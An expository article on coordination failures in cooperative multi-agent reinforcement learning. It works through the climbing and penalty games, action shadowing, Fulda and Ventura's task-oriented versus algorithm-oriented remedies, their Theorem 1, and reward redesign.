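# Changing the task or changing the learner: two ways to improve cooperative multi-agent learning

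## What goes wrong when several agents learn one task together?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn a shared task by trial and error. Its uses include robots that carry a load together and city traffic control (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012, *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*). Each agent acts, receives a reward, which is a number that measures how well the step went, and moves towards actions that have brought higher rewards. This process has good guarantees for a single agent, but most of them no longer hold for a team of learners. The team often settles on joint behaviour that no agent can improve on by itself, even though the team as a whole could do much better. A designer can change the task's rewards to prevent this, or change the learners so that they cope with the rewards they get. Both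 remedies depend on knowing how joint learning fails, and two tables of nine numbers are enough to show most of it.

### A single learner

After each step, an agent receives a number called its reward. It chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state of the environment. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

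Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, is a simple way to find such a policy, and much of the work on coordination uses it for that reason. The agent keeps a table with one entry, a Q-value, for each pair of state and action. The entry estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and chooses the best-looking action from then on. Suppose it takes a in s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then revises the entry:

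Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxᵤ Q(s′, u) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If the task has only one state, so that the agent faces the same choice again and again, the look-ahead term drops out and the rule becomes Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + αr. The Q-value of an action is then a running average of the rewards it has brought, and this averaging causes much of the trouble in teams.

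An agent also has to explore by trying actions that currently look poor. An agent using the ε-greedy rule picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. An agent using the softmax rule picks action a with a probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/τ). Designers usually lower the "temperature" τ as learning goes on, which shifts the agent's choices from almost random to almost greedy. A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment will arrive at the true values if it keeps trying every action and lowers its learning rate slowly enough.

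### Several learners with a shared reward

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, which has a set of agents, a set of states, a transition function, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. At every step, all agents choose their actions at once. These choices form the joint action, which determines the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. The game is fully cooperative when all agents have the same reward function, so that each receives the shared reward in full. A Markov game with a single state is a matrix game, which can be written as a table if there are two agents.

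A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected reward by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. It is Pareto-optimal if no other joint policy makes some agent better off without making another worse off. When all agents share one reward, every Pareto-optimal joint policy is also a Nash equilibrium, because it already gives every agent the maximum expected reward. But a Nash equilibrium may not be Pareto-optimal, and a team can get stuck in one with far less reward than the best, because no agent can increase the reward by changing its policy alone.

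Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguished two kinds of learner, a distinction researchers still use. An independent learner sees its own action and reward and keeps Q-values for its own actions only. A joint-action learner also sees the other agents' actions and keeps a Q-value for every joint action, which takes much more memory. Matignon and colleagues point out that with seven agents and six actions each, independent learners store 42 values per state in total, while a single joint-action learner needs 6⁷, or 279,936. Joint-action learners also need to observe the other agents' actions, which they cannot do reliably in many applications, including robotics.

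### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier also introduced two games that researchers have used as test cases ever since. In the climbing game, two agents each pick a, b or c, and both receive the number in the cell for their pair of choices.

| Shared reward | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
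| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is (a, a), which pays 11. It is a Nash equilibrium, and so is (b, b), which pays 7. Anyone with the table in front of them would choose (a, a), but independent learners do not have the table. Early in learning, agent 1 faces a partner that is still choosing more or less at random, and its Q-values approach these averages:

- a: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33
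- b: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.67
- c: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67

Action a is part of the best joint action, but it has the lowest value of the three for agent 1. Agent 2's values, calculated from the columns, are −6.33 for a, −7.67 for b and 3.67 for c. Both agents therefore drift to c. Agent 1 would value a above c only if agent 2 chose a more than about 61% of the time (assuming it divides the rest evenly between b and c), but agent 2 is moving away from a for the same reason as agent 1.

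They do not stay at (c, c), because it is not an equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier traced how Q-learners move from there. While agent 2 mostly plays c, agent 1 occasionally tries b and receives 6 instead of 5, so it switches to b. Agent 2 then receives 7 instead of 6 when it also plays b, so it switches too. They stop at (b, b), because reaching (a, a) would require both agents to switch in the same round, and if only one switches to a, both receive −30. Suppose each agent picks at random in one round out of ten and otherwise plays b. Both then play a in one round out of 900, while in 56 rounds out of 900 one plays a and the other plays b. An agent that tries a therefore almost always receives −30.

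Fulda and Ventura (2007), in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, gave this effect the name action shadowing. Its cause is that the reward depends on the joint action while the agent updates a value for its own action alone, so that many different results feed one entry. In their notation, agent i's Q-value is a weighted mixture,

Qᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) = Σ p(**a** | aᵢ) Qᵢ(sᵢ, **a**),

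where the sum runs over joint actions **a** and p(**a** | aᵢ) is the probability of each one when agent i picks aᵢ. The weights come from the partners' behaviour. An individual action shadows a joint action when the agent's best policy selects the individual action even though the joint action is worth more than every joint action that contains it. Nothing that agent 1 can reach with c pays more than 5, yet c wins on average, so c shadows (a, a). Since (a, a) is also the best result in the whole table, Fulda and Ventura would class the case as maximal action shadowing.

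Matignon and colleagues define a closely related notion, the shadowed equilibrium, by the lowest reward the team can receive when one agent alone changes its action. The team can receive −30 if one agent departs from (a, a) or (b, b), but never less than 0 if one departs from (c, c). By their definition, (c, c) therefore shadows both equilibria, including the mediocre one.

The penalties make the climbing game vivid, but the average can mislead without any. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, use a table with no negative number in it:

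| Agent 1 (rows) / Agent 2 (columns) | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Against a random partner, a is worth 3.33, b 3.67 and c 4.33, so the agents tend towards (c, c). Here (c, c) is itself an equilibrium, so they stay there and collect 7 instead of the possible 10. This is relative overgeneralization, in which agents end up in a worse equilibrium because its actions do better against arbitrary partners. Wei and Luke treat it as a specific and especially troublesome form of action shadowing. The term "relative overgeneralization" comes from research on cooperative coevolution, where separate populations of partial solutions evolve side by side and each candidate is scored on how well it combines with the others. Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, found that broad, low peaks pull such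 populations away from narrow, higher ones. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* calls the winners jacks-of-all-trades. They do reasonably well with the average collaborator, whereas the ideal partner may do badly with almost everyone except its counterpart.

According to Wei and Luke, the effect needs at least three actions per agent, and a short calculation confirms this for two agents with a shared reward. Suppose each agent has two actions. The better equilibrium pays A and the worse one pays D. The reward is B if only agent 1 plays its half of the better equilibrium, and C if only agent 2 does. Against a random partner, agent 1 prefers its half of the worse equilibrium only if C + D > A + B, and agent 2 only if B + D > A + C. Adding the two conditions gives D > A, which contradicts the assumption that A is the better payoff. Small textbook games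 with two actions per agent therefore don't show the problem.

Strictly speaking, the climbing game fits the definition of action shadowing better than relative overgeneralization. Agent 1's average payoff is slightly higher for b than for a, agent 2's is higher for a than for b, and the action that attracts both agents is not part of any equilibrium. Wei and Luke still count the game as a test of relative overgeneralization, as does *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, a 2023 paper on neural-network learners, and the label matters little.

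The game is hard in practice too. Independent Q-learners reached (a, a) in 16% of 500 trials in Matignon and colleagues' experiments and in 1,661 of 10,000 runs in Wei and Luke's, although both groups tuned the settings to favour the algorithm. Neural networks do not remove the difficulty by themselves. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), the baseline without a special correction still converged to a local optimum. *QSIM* (2026) uses the same payoffs in a different order to test whether a learner can escape such an optimum, and notes that many algorithms get stuck at safer choices.

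### The penalty game

The second game from 1998 has two best joint actions instead of one. The number k is zero or negative.

| Agent 1 (rows) / Agent 2 (columns) | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **c** | k | 0 | 10 |

Both (a, a) and (c, c) give a reward of 10. Suppose each agent has correctly learned that a and c are the actions that can lead to 10. It still does not know which to pick, and two of the four combinations of a and c give a reward of k. This is the equilibrium selection problem, in which several joint actions are tied for best and agents get a poor result if they each pick a different one. Fulda and Ventura use the term more narrowly than game theorists, who also apply it to the choice between good and bad equilibria. Matignon and colleagues call the problem Pareto-selection, and Wei and Luke call it miscoordination. A tie alone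 does not create the problem, because if k were 10, all four combinations would be optimal and the agents could choose freely.

In small games, chance often decides which of several equally good outcomes the agents settle on. Claus and Boutilier ran independent learners on a two-action game that gives a reward of 10 when the agents' actions match and 0 when they don't. When both agents play at random, each action earns an average reward of 5, so neither agent has reason to prefer one. Once the agents begin to favour whatever has worked, a small chance lead for one action makes it the better choice for the partner, and the lead grows. The learners coordinated quickly and reached each equilibrium in about half of the trials.

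A heavy penalty changes this, because it adds action shadowing to the tie. Against a random partner, a and c each have an expected reward of (10 + k)/3 and b has 2/3, so b looks best when k is below −8. At k = −100, Claus and Boutilier regarded convergence to (b, b), which gives a reward of 2, as virtually assured. At the same penalty, Matignon and colleagues got Q-learners to an optimal equilibrium in 97% of trials. The exploration schedule probably explains most of the disagreement. In a separate set of 1,000 trials per schedule, Matignon and colleagues started the softmax temperature at 5,000 and multiplied it by a fixed factor after each repetition. The success rate was zero with a factor of 0.9, 61.7% with 0.99 and 96.6% with 0.997, but it fell to 73.4% with 0.998. A designer who did not already know the answer would have had trouble finding the right factor.

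Researchers still use both games to test agents that train independently, for example in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025).

### Changing partners, noise and exploration

Fulda and Ventura proved that a cooperative team of Q-learners behaves optimally if each agent learns a best reply and neither maximal action shadowing nor the equilibrium selection problem is present. They group the remaining problems under "poor individual behavior". Matignon and colleagues divide these remaining problems further. They list five difficulties for independent learners, which include shadowed equilibria and Pareto-selection and add non-stationarity, stochasticity and what they call alter-exploration.

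Non-stationarity means that the environment changes while the agent learns. An independent learner faces this problem because its partners are part of its environment and are learning too. An action that earned a reward of 6 earlier may now earn 7 or −30 because a partner has changed its policy. Panait and Luke (2003), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe how each agent's adaptation changes what the others need to learn, and how their adaptation in turn makes the first agent's new behaviour obsolete. The convergence guarantee for Q-learning assumes fixed transition probabilities and rewards, so it no longer applies.

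Stochasticity is noise in the task itself. One variant of the climbing game changes only the reward for (b, b), which becomes 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, so (a, a) is still best. But an agent that plays b now receives 14, 0, 6 or −30, and cannot tell which differences come from its partner and which from chance. If it gives too much weight to the 14, it will mistake b for the best action. But c will seem better than a if the agent gives too much weight to the −30 that a sometimes brings. A learner therefore cannot avoid action shadowing simply by remembering the highest reward each action has ever brought.

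Alter-exploration is the disturbance that one agent's exploration causes in what the others learn. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them explores in a given round is

ψ = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each agent explores by choosing a random action with probability ε = 0.1, at least one agent explores in 19% of rounds with two agents, 41% with five and 65% with ten. For a simulated surface with 270 independently controlled actuators, Matignon and colleagues cut ε to 0.0005, and at least one actuator still explores in about 13% of rounds. An exploration rate high enough for each agent to try enough different actions can leave hardly any rounds in which every agent uses what it has learned.

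Exploration can also undo success. Suppose two climbing-game agents have found (a, a), agent 1's value for a is 11, and the learning rate is 0.1. If agent 2 tries b while exploring, agent 1 receives −30 and its value for a drops to 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 30 = 6.9. A second b in a row lowers it to 3.21 and a third to −0.11. At that point c, which pays 0 against a, looks better, and agent 1 leaves the best equilibrium even though agent 2 never changed its policy. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single b is enough. Wei and Luke call this optimal policy destruction. They observed it in a noisy version of the game, where a pair of learners that preferred (a, a) after about 2,000 steps had switched to (c, c) some 500 steps later. Less exploration lowers the risk but also makes the agents less likely to find (a, a) at all.

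### What seeing the partner's actions changes

Much of this seems to come from a lack of information, but Claus and Boutilier found that joint-action learners, which have more information, did little better. These learners hold a separate value for each of the nine cells, so they can learn that (a, a) gives a reward of 11. On the simple matching game, however, they coordinated only somewhat faster than independent learners, and on games with several equilibria they too could end up in a poor one.

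This happens because each agent picks only its own action, so it needs a single value for that action. It computes that value by averaging the action's cells in its table, weighting each cell by how often the partner has chosen the matching action so far. If the partner has played a, b and c equally often, the joint-action learner averages the 11 in its table with the other two rewards and values a at (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33. The independent learner reached the same value by averaging its rewards.

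Claus and Boutilier proved that the probability that the team is playing an equilibrium approaches 1 if learning rates fall at a suitable pace, every agent keeps trying all its actions, and exploration fades out. The theorem applies to both kinds of learner, but it does not specify which equilibrium they reach or give a useful bound on how long they take. After watching its partner play c for a thousand rounds, a joint-action learner needs a long run of contrary evidence to change its estimate of the partner, and by then it explores less and learns more slowly.

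Panait and Luke called the result disturbing because the agents had complete information about the team and the environment. But the result applies to only one way of using that information. When Claus and Boutilier changed the selection rule to weigh an action's best case by the likelihood that the partner would match it, the joint-action learners reached an optimal equilibrium of the penalty game every time.

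## What are the two approaches, and where does the distinction come from?

Claus and Boutilier handled the penalty game by changing how their agents chose actions. They could also have changed the game, for example by setting the penalty k to zero. Fulda and Ventura, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, named these two options in 2007. In a task-oriented approach, the designer constrains the task's rewards so that no agent faces action shadowing or the equilibrium selection problem. In an algorithm-oriented approach, the designer leaves the rewards alone and builds a learner that copes with both problems. The distinction takes up one paragraph of their paper, which is mostly about a theorem giving three conditions under which a team of Q-learners is sure to find the best joint behaviour.

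They wanted such conditions because most algorithms of the time became intractable as the number of agents grew. Some required every agent to see the others' actions, or required the task to have exactly one best solution. If designers knew which problems a learner has to solve, they could pick a remedy for each that suited their system.

### A wider meaning of "cooperative"

A fully cooperative game gives all agents the same reward. Fulda and Ventura use a weaker definition, calling a system cooperative if any joint action that is best for one agent is also best for all the others. Suppose the joint action (a, a) gives agent 1 a reward of 10 and agent 2 a reward of 3, and every other joint action gives both agents less than they get from (a, a). The system is cooperative even if agent 1 prefers (b, b) to (c, c) and agent 2 prefers the reverse. The prisoner's dilemma is not cooperative in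 this sense, because each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

A joint action that gives every agent its highest value is a coordination equilibrium, and it is strict if it is the only one. An agent's value is its joint Q-value Qᵢ*(sᵢ, **a**), the return agent i can expect if the team plays joint action **a** in state sᵢ and then follows the joint policy that is best for agent i. In a game with one state and no future, this is agent i's payoff for **a** in the payoff matrix. No agent can gain by leaving a coordination equilibrium, and no other joint action is better for anyone, so it is both a Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimal. Fulda and Ventura call a solution with both properties system optimal.

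### Theorem 1 and its proof

Let âᵢ be the action that agent i has learned to take. According to Theorem 1, the agents' learned actions form a system-optimal solution of a cooperative system if three conditions hold:

1. **Best reply:** each âᵢ is the best reply to the other agents' behaviour.
2. **No shadowing:** for no agent is there a joint action worth more than every joint action that contains âᵢ.
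3. **Single optimum:** no two different joint actions are tied for the highest value.

Consider one agent i and the action âᵢ it has learned. By the best-reply condition, the no-shadowing condition applies to âᵢ. The best joint action in the table therefore cannot be worth more than every joint action containing âᵢ, so at least one of those is also a best joint action. Because the system is cooperative, that joint action is best for all the other agents too. By the single-optimum condition, there is only one such joint action, so âᵢ must be agent i's part of it. The same holds for every agent, so their separate choices form the one best joint action, which is a strict coordination equilibrium.

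In the climbing game, two Q-learners stuck at (b, b) meet two of the conditions, because each is playing a best reply and the highest reward, 11, appears only once in the table. But b can yield at most 7, so the no-shadowing condition fails. In the penalty game, the single-optimum condition fails instead, because two cells have the highest reward, 10.

(For the theorem it makes no difference whether the shadowing is maximal. If any joint action is worth more than everything âᵢ can lead to, then so is the best one.)

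The three conditions are sufficient, but not all are necessary. For example, a tie does no harm in the penalty game with k = 10, and independent learners usually resolve the tie in the simple matching game. The no-shadowing condition is harder to drop. If the team plays a best joint action, each agent's action earns the highest payoff in the table. A team whose agents all play best replies therefore cannot be optimal while one of them is subject to shadowing. Fulda and Ventura likewise write that maximal action shadowing always causes a coordination problem if the agents' interests do not conflict.

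### Can a learner meet these conditions?

Fulda and Ventura knew that other sets of conditions would also guarantee a good result. One alternative is to require a game that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating any action that is always worse than another. They preferred their own set because a designer can address each condition through the learning algorithm, "without placing additional constraints on the cooperative learning environment".

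This is only partly true of the conditions as written. The task's rewards determine how many joint actions tie for best, and no learner can change that number. A learner can at most make the tie harmless, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

The no-shadowing condition depends on all the learners together. In the climbing game, agent 1's best reply to a partner that picks at random is c. An agent that has correctly learned this meets the best-reply condition and, as a result, violates the no-shadowing condition. Once the partner has settled on a, agent 1's best reply is a and there is no more shadowing. The theorem is therefore most useful for describing the outcome a team has reached. A designer can use it to identify which of three things went wrong, but not to work out how to reach the good outcome.

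### The remedies on each side

Fulda and Ventura sorted the known remedies by problem and by approach. They left out poor individual learning, which they considered too broad a topic for the paper.

| Problem | Task-oriented | Algorithm-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| **Action shadowing** | Dominant strategies | Joint-action learning; optimistic updates and exploration; variable learning rates |
| **Equilibrium selection** | A unique optimal solution | Emergent coordination; social conventions; strategic learners |

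A dominant strategy is best for an agent whatever its partners do. If all agents have one, averaging over their partners' actions cannot mislead them, because the same action is best for each agent in every case. If there is only one optimal solution, the agents don't need to agree on which of several equally good solutions to choose.

The remedies on the algorithm side are more varied. A joint-action learner keeps the 11 and the −30 in separate entries. An optimistic learner can't observe its partners' actions, but it stores the highest reward each of its own actions has ever brought, which has the same effect in a task without noise. Learners with a variable learning rate change their behaviour slowly when they are doing well and quickly when they are not, so some barely change while others adapt.

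When several joint actions are equally good, designers can rely on emergent coordination, the tendency of agents that keep looking for best replies to settle into compatible habits. Fulda and Ventura cite a six-legged robot learning to walk, load balancing in networks and robots pushing a box. Designers can also use a social convention that settles the choice in advance, like a rule to drive on the right, or strategic learners, which model their partners' behavior and choose the best reply to it.

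A remedy listed in the table doesn't necessarily work. Fulda and Ventura listed WoLF ("win or learn fast"), a family of variable-rate learners, as a remedy for action shadowing, and thought it could avoid the equilibrium selection problem only if the task had a unique optimum. Matignon and colleagues later tested one member of the family, and the results contradicted both assessments. It never reached the best joint action in the climbing game or in the penalty game with k = −100, but it did in every trial of the penalty game with k = 0, which has two optima and no heavy penalty.

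In joint-action learning, an agent sees its partner's actions, but Claus and Boutilier found that this does little good if the agent then averages over them. The term action shadowing has since become established, and the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits its definition to Fulda and Ventura. Atif, Atif, Hajji and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, use the concept to explain one drawback of such averaging. They trained two predators to chase two prey on a grid, using a shared table of values for the predators' 25 joint moves. In one version, each predator averaged over its partner's possible moves, while in the other, both took the best joint move in the table.

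On a 5×5 grid, with prey faster than the predators and no limit on stamina, taking the best joint move cut the capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7. It helped little or not at all in the other settings on that grid. On an 8×8 grid it made the predators 6 to 15% slower to catch prey in every setting, probably because they lacked experience. In 80 to 94% of their visits to a state, they had never tried the joint move with the highest value in their table. The task is a weak test of teamwork because one predator could catch prey alone. Still, a table of joint actions seems to remove shadowing only if the agents take the highest-valued joint action and have tried it often enough to know its value.

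### The claim that one approach is better

Fulda and Ventura judged algorithm-oriented approaches superior in general because these approaches allow general-purpose learners, which learn effective policies "regardless of the reward structure". They offered only this argument for the claim, and gave no experiment or proof comparing the two approaches.

They still thought task-oriented approaches were worth knowing, because a learner built for a constrained environment can be simpler. For example, if the rewards exclude ties, the algorithm doesn't need a way to break them. Some published convergence proofs relied on such a constraint by assuming a unique optimal solution.

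### Incremental Policy Learning

To show that the conditions could guide a design, Fulda and Ventura built an algorithm that addresses them one at a time. It estimates values with the ordinary Q-learning update. To counter action shadowing, each agent observes the others' actions and keeps a value for every joint action, although it sees only its own reward. To handle ties, the algorithm uses a method Fulda and Ventura had published three years earlier.

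Fulda and Ventura (2004), in *Incremental policy learning*, had assumed that each agent has some way to recognise whether the team has just reached a coordination equilibrium. The 2007 version uses the agent's own table for this. Each agent holds a probability p for each of its actions, starting from any positive numbers that add up to 1. In every round it draws an action from these probabilities, receives a reward r and updates its joint table. It then compares r with r_max, the highest value in the table. If r is at least r_max, the agent changes its probabilities:

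- for the action it just took, p ← p + α(1 − p)
- for every other action, p ← p − αp

If r is lower, the probabilities do not change. With five equally likely actions and α = 0.1, one success raises the chosen action's probability from 0.20 to 0.28 and lowers each of the others to 0.18. If both agents start this way, the chance that they repeat the successful pair rises from 4% to 7.8%. Further successes raise it more, and the agents settle on whichever of the tied optima they happen to reach early and often. Penalties do not directly affect the probabilities. In the climbing game, an agent that already has the 11 in its table would be no less likely to play a after receiving −30.

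In the test, two agents with five actions each repeatedly played a one-state game. Five of the 25 cells, chosen at random, gave both agents a reward of 25. Every other cell held a random whole number from 0 to 24, drawn separately for each agent, so the game was cooperative only in the wider sense. When the agents first played at random until their tables had settled, and then adjusted their probabilities, they consistently learned to play one of the five optima. Fulda and Ventura thought this controlled procedure was of limited interest, so they also let the agents learn values and probabilities at the same time, and averaged the results over 100 trials for each α.

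Under these conditions the agents sometimes failed, because their probabilities could settle before the table showed that 25 was better than, for example, 23. A smaller α made this rarer but slowed learning, and performance declined only gradually as α approached 1. The test gives little evidence of how the algorithm compares with others, because Fulda and Ventura did not run other algorithms on the same games. It also does not confirm Theorem 1, because the five planted optima violate the theorem's single-optimum condition. The support for the tie-breaking part comes from the 2004 paper.

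The guarantee holds for deterministic settings and a sufficiently small α. Fulda and Ventura found that the algorithm still performed well with random noise added to the rewards, but the guarantee does not cover this case because noise can make a joint action look better than it is. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a joint action worth 24 will bring 25 or more in about 16% of rounds, and each time the agents will treat it as a success. The algorithm also shares two drawbacks that Fulda and Ventura had found in earlier work: the agents must see one another's actions, and the table grows from 25 entries for two agents to almost 9.8 million for ten. For larger teams, Fulda and Ventura suggested storing only the joint actions that matter.

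### What the best-reply condition hides

The three conditions do not include reward noise or exploration by partners. The theorem holds even when these are present, because it assumes that every agent has ended up with a best reply. But they are a large part of what stops agents from reaching or keeping a best reply, as when a partner's exploration drives an agent away from (a, a) in the climbing game.

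The version of distributed Q-learning that Matignon and colleagues tested is an optimistic learner with remedies for shadowing and ties, the two problems that Fulda and Ventura analysed in detail. It found the best joint action in every trial of the ordinary climbing game. In the noisy version it succeeded in only 7% of trials, because its agents stored the reward of 14 that (b, b) sometimes gives. The remedies therefore dealt with the two problems only when rewards had no noise.

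Fulda and Ventura gave two reasons why Q-learners often do well anyway. An agent needs to rank its actions correctly but doesn't need their exact values, and a team that reaches an equilibrium tends to stay there. Neither reason guarantees good performance. They also assumed that one agent's state never affects another agent's later state, which is unlikely to hold when two robots carry the same load.

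### Where the line between task and learner blurs

The division assumes that rewards belong to the task and everything else belongs to the learner, but some common techniques don't fit neatly on either side. Potential-based shaping, for example, gives the agent extra reward whenever it moves to a state with a higher score. Atif and colleagues note that this is equivalent to giving the agent's table a different starting value in each state. The same learning process can therefore count as a redesigned reward or a redesigned learner, depending on whether the programmer puts the numbers in the reward or in the table's starting values.

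Rewards that an agent computes for itself raise the same difficulty. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) separates the extrinsic reward, which the task defines, from an intrinsic reward, which is tuned so that an agent learning from it collects as much extrinsic reward as possible over its lifetime. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a model that splits the environment into an external part, which contains the task, and an internal part, which belongs to the agent and computes the reward signal.

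*Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) gives an example with several agents. An agent's reward is β times the game's payoff plus (1 − β) times the payoff it imagines it would get by playing against itself. In the climbing game, the imagined payoffs would be the diagonal entries of the table, 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c. Against a random partner, both agents would then prefer a as long as β is below 0.375. This would remove the shadowing without changing the task's payoff table. The remedy meets the definition of algorithm-oriented, but it works by changing the rewards the agent learns from, and the agent has to know the diagonal payoffs in advance.

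Fulda and Ventura came close to this themselves when they proposed replacing the Q-function, for agents with conflicting interests, with a measure of how good a compromise is. This change inside the learner would turn an adversarial system into a cooperative one.

In arguing for changing the algorithm, Fulda and Ventura also assume that a general remedy has to be a general learner. *GARDEN* (2026) describes an attempt to get generality from the rewards instead. A large language model writes a reward function for a whole family of cooperative tasks and tests its drafts in trial learning runs, while the learning algorithm stays fixed. This approach is task-oriented in Fulda and Ventura's sense because it controls the rewards. But they preferred changing the algorithm mainly to spare designers from starting again with every new task, and *GARDEN*'s approach has the same aim.

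## Can a task's rewards be set so that the coordination problems do not arise?

A designer who knows every payoff in a game as small as the climbing game can always remove both problems, but removing the penalties alone does not work. In a larger task, success depends on how much the designer knows about the solution. The altered climbing and penalty games below are illustrative calculations, not published experiments.

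### Removing the penalties

Suppose the designer replaces both −30s in the climbing game with 0.

| Agent 1 (rows) / Agent 2 (columns) | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a random partner, agent 1 now averages 3.67 with a, 4.33 with b and 1.67 with c. It therefore prefers b, which earns at most 7, so b shadows (a, a). For agent 2, a and c tie at 3.67, and chance decides which it favors first. If agent 1 has moved to b by then, agent 2's best reply is also b, and the team returns to (b, b).

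The change helps. Agent 1 now prefers action *a* when agent 2 chooses it more than 37% of the time (with the rest split evenly), compared with 61% in the original game. But a partner that picks at random chooses *a* only a third of the time, which is still below the threshold.

### Making the best action dominant

Fulda and Ventura proposed a stronger constraint to prevent shadowing, that every agent have a dominant strategy. In the original climbing game, this requires changing four payoffs, to 8 for (a, b), 7 for (a, c), 8 for (b, a) and 6 for (c, a).

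| Agent 1 (rows) / Agent 2 (columns) | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| **b** | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| **c** | 6 | 0 | 5 |

Agent 1 chooses a row, so it compares the payoffs within each column. Its actions a, b and c are worth 11, 8 and 6 if agent 2 plays a; 8, 7 and 0 if agent 2 plays b; and 7, 6 and 5 if agent 2 plays c. Agent 2 compares the payoffs within each row, which are 11, 8 and 7 in the first; 8, 7 and 6 in the second; and 6, 0 and 5 in the third. Action a has the highest payoff in all six comparisons. If the other five payoffs stay as they are, the four changed payoffs are the smallest whole numbers that make this true.

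Shadowing is now impossible because a is agent 1's best choice whatever agent 2 does. Changing agent 1's part of any joint action to a cannot lower the reward, so no joint action can be worth more than every joint action in which agent 1 plays a. An agent's estimates can still be wrong for a while. If agent 1 has tried a only against c and b only against a, it has seen a reward of 7 for a and 8 for b, so b looks better. More experience corrects that mistake, whereas in the original game more experience with a random partner confirms the wrong ranking.

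If two agents share a reward and action a is strictly dominant for each, then (a, a) is the only optimal joint action. From any other joint action, the agents not playing a can switch to it one at a time, and each switch raises the reward. This does not hold when the players' interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is dominant, but both players do worse than if they had both cooperated.

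The method's weakness is that to choose the four numbers, the designer had to know that (a, a) was the best joint action and which payoffs the new ones had to exceed. A designer who knew this could simply program both agents to play a.

### What it costs to install an equilibrium

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) studied an outsider who cannot change a game's rules but can promise the players extra payments that depend on what everyone does. They proved that the least the outsider must pay to make a chosen joint action dominant is the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by deviating from it alone. If the joint action is an equilibrium, nobody can gain by deviating alone, so the outsider pays nothing.

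In the climbing game, the outsider would promise agent 1 slightly more than 37 for playing a when agent 2 plays b, and slightly more than 6 when agent 2 plays c. Agent 2 would need promises of slightly more than 37 for playing a when agent 1 plays b, and slightly more than 5 when agent 1 plays c. If both agents believe the promises, both play a and the outsider pays nothing. The altered table above contains the same promises, rounded up to the next whole number.

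The theorem also applies to bad equilibria. An outsider could bring about the mediocre (b, b) for free, while (c, c), which is not an equilibrium, would cost 1 per round. The cost therefore can't be used to decide which equilibrium to choose.

Monderer and Tennenholtz assumed that players understand the promises. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) instead assumed no-regret learners, whose long-run average reward is at least as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their mediator pays each player a small bonus for playing its part of the target, plus 1 if someone else does not play theirs. Over T rounds, both the average payment and the deviation from the target shrink towards zero at a rate of about T^(−1/4). The total payment has to keep growing, because no fixed budget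 is enough for every no-regret learner. In *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021) had already found a similar result for a designer who pays for every departure from the original payoffs, and noted that an attacker could use the same method.

Independent Q-learners do not have this no-regret guarantee, so these results do not directly cover the agents in the climbing game. Games with several steps are also harder. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the mediator sees only the moves players actually make, no constant limit on the payment per round is enough in general. Some incentives must be attached to situations that players rarely reach, so they must be very large to have an effect. Zhang and colleagues also gave a version for mediators that see the players' full strategies and can recommend actions. It finds the best equilibrium while steering players towards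 it, so the mediator does not need to know that equilibrium in advance, but it must still know the whole game.

### Making the optimum unique

Fulda and Ventura's other constraint is that the optimum must be unique. In the penalty game with k = −100, lowering the payoff for (c, c) from 10 to 9 is enough to satisfy it.

| Agent 1 (rows) / Agent 2 (columns) | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | −100 |
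| **b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **c** | −100 | 0 | 9 |

The best joint action is now (a, a) alone. But against a partner that chooses at random, a averages −30 and b averages 0.67, so b still shadows the optimum. The agents are still likely to settle for a reward of 2. The simple matching game has the opposite pattern, a tie but no shadowing, so a designer has to check for the two problems separately.

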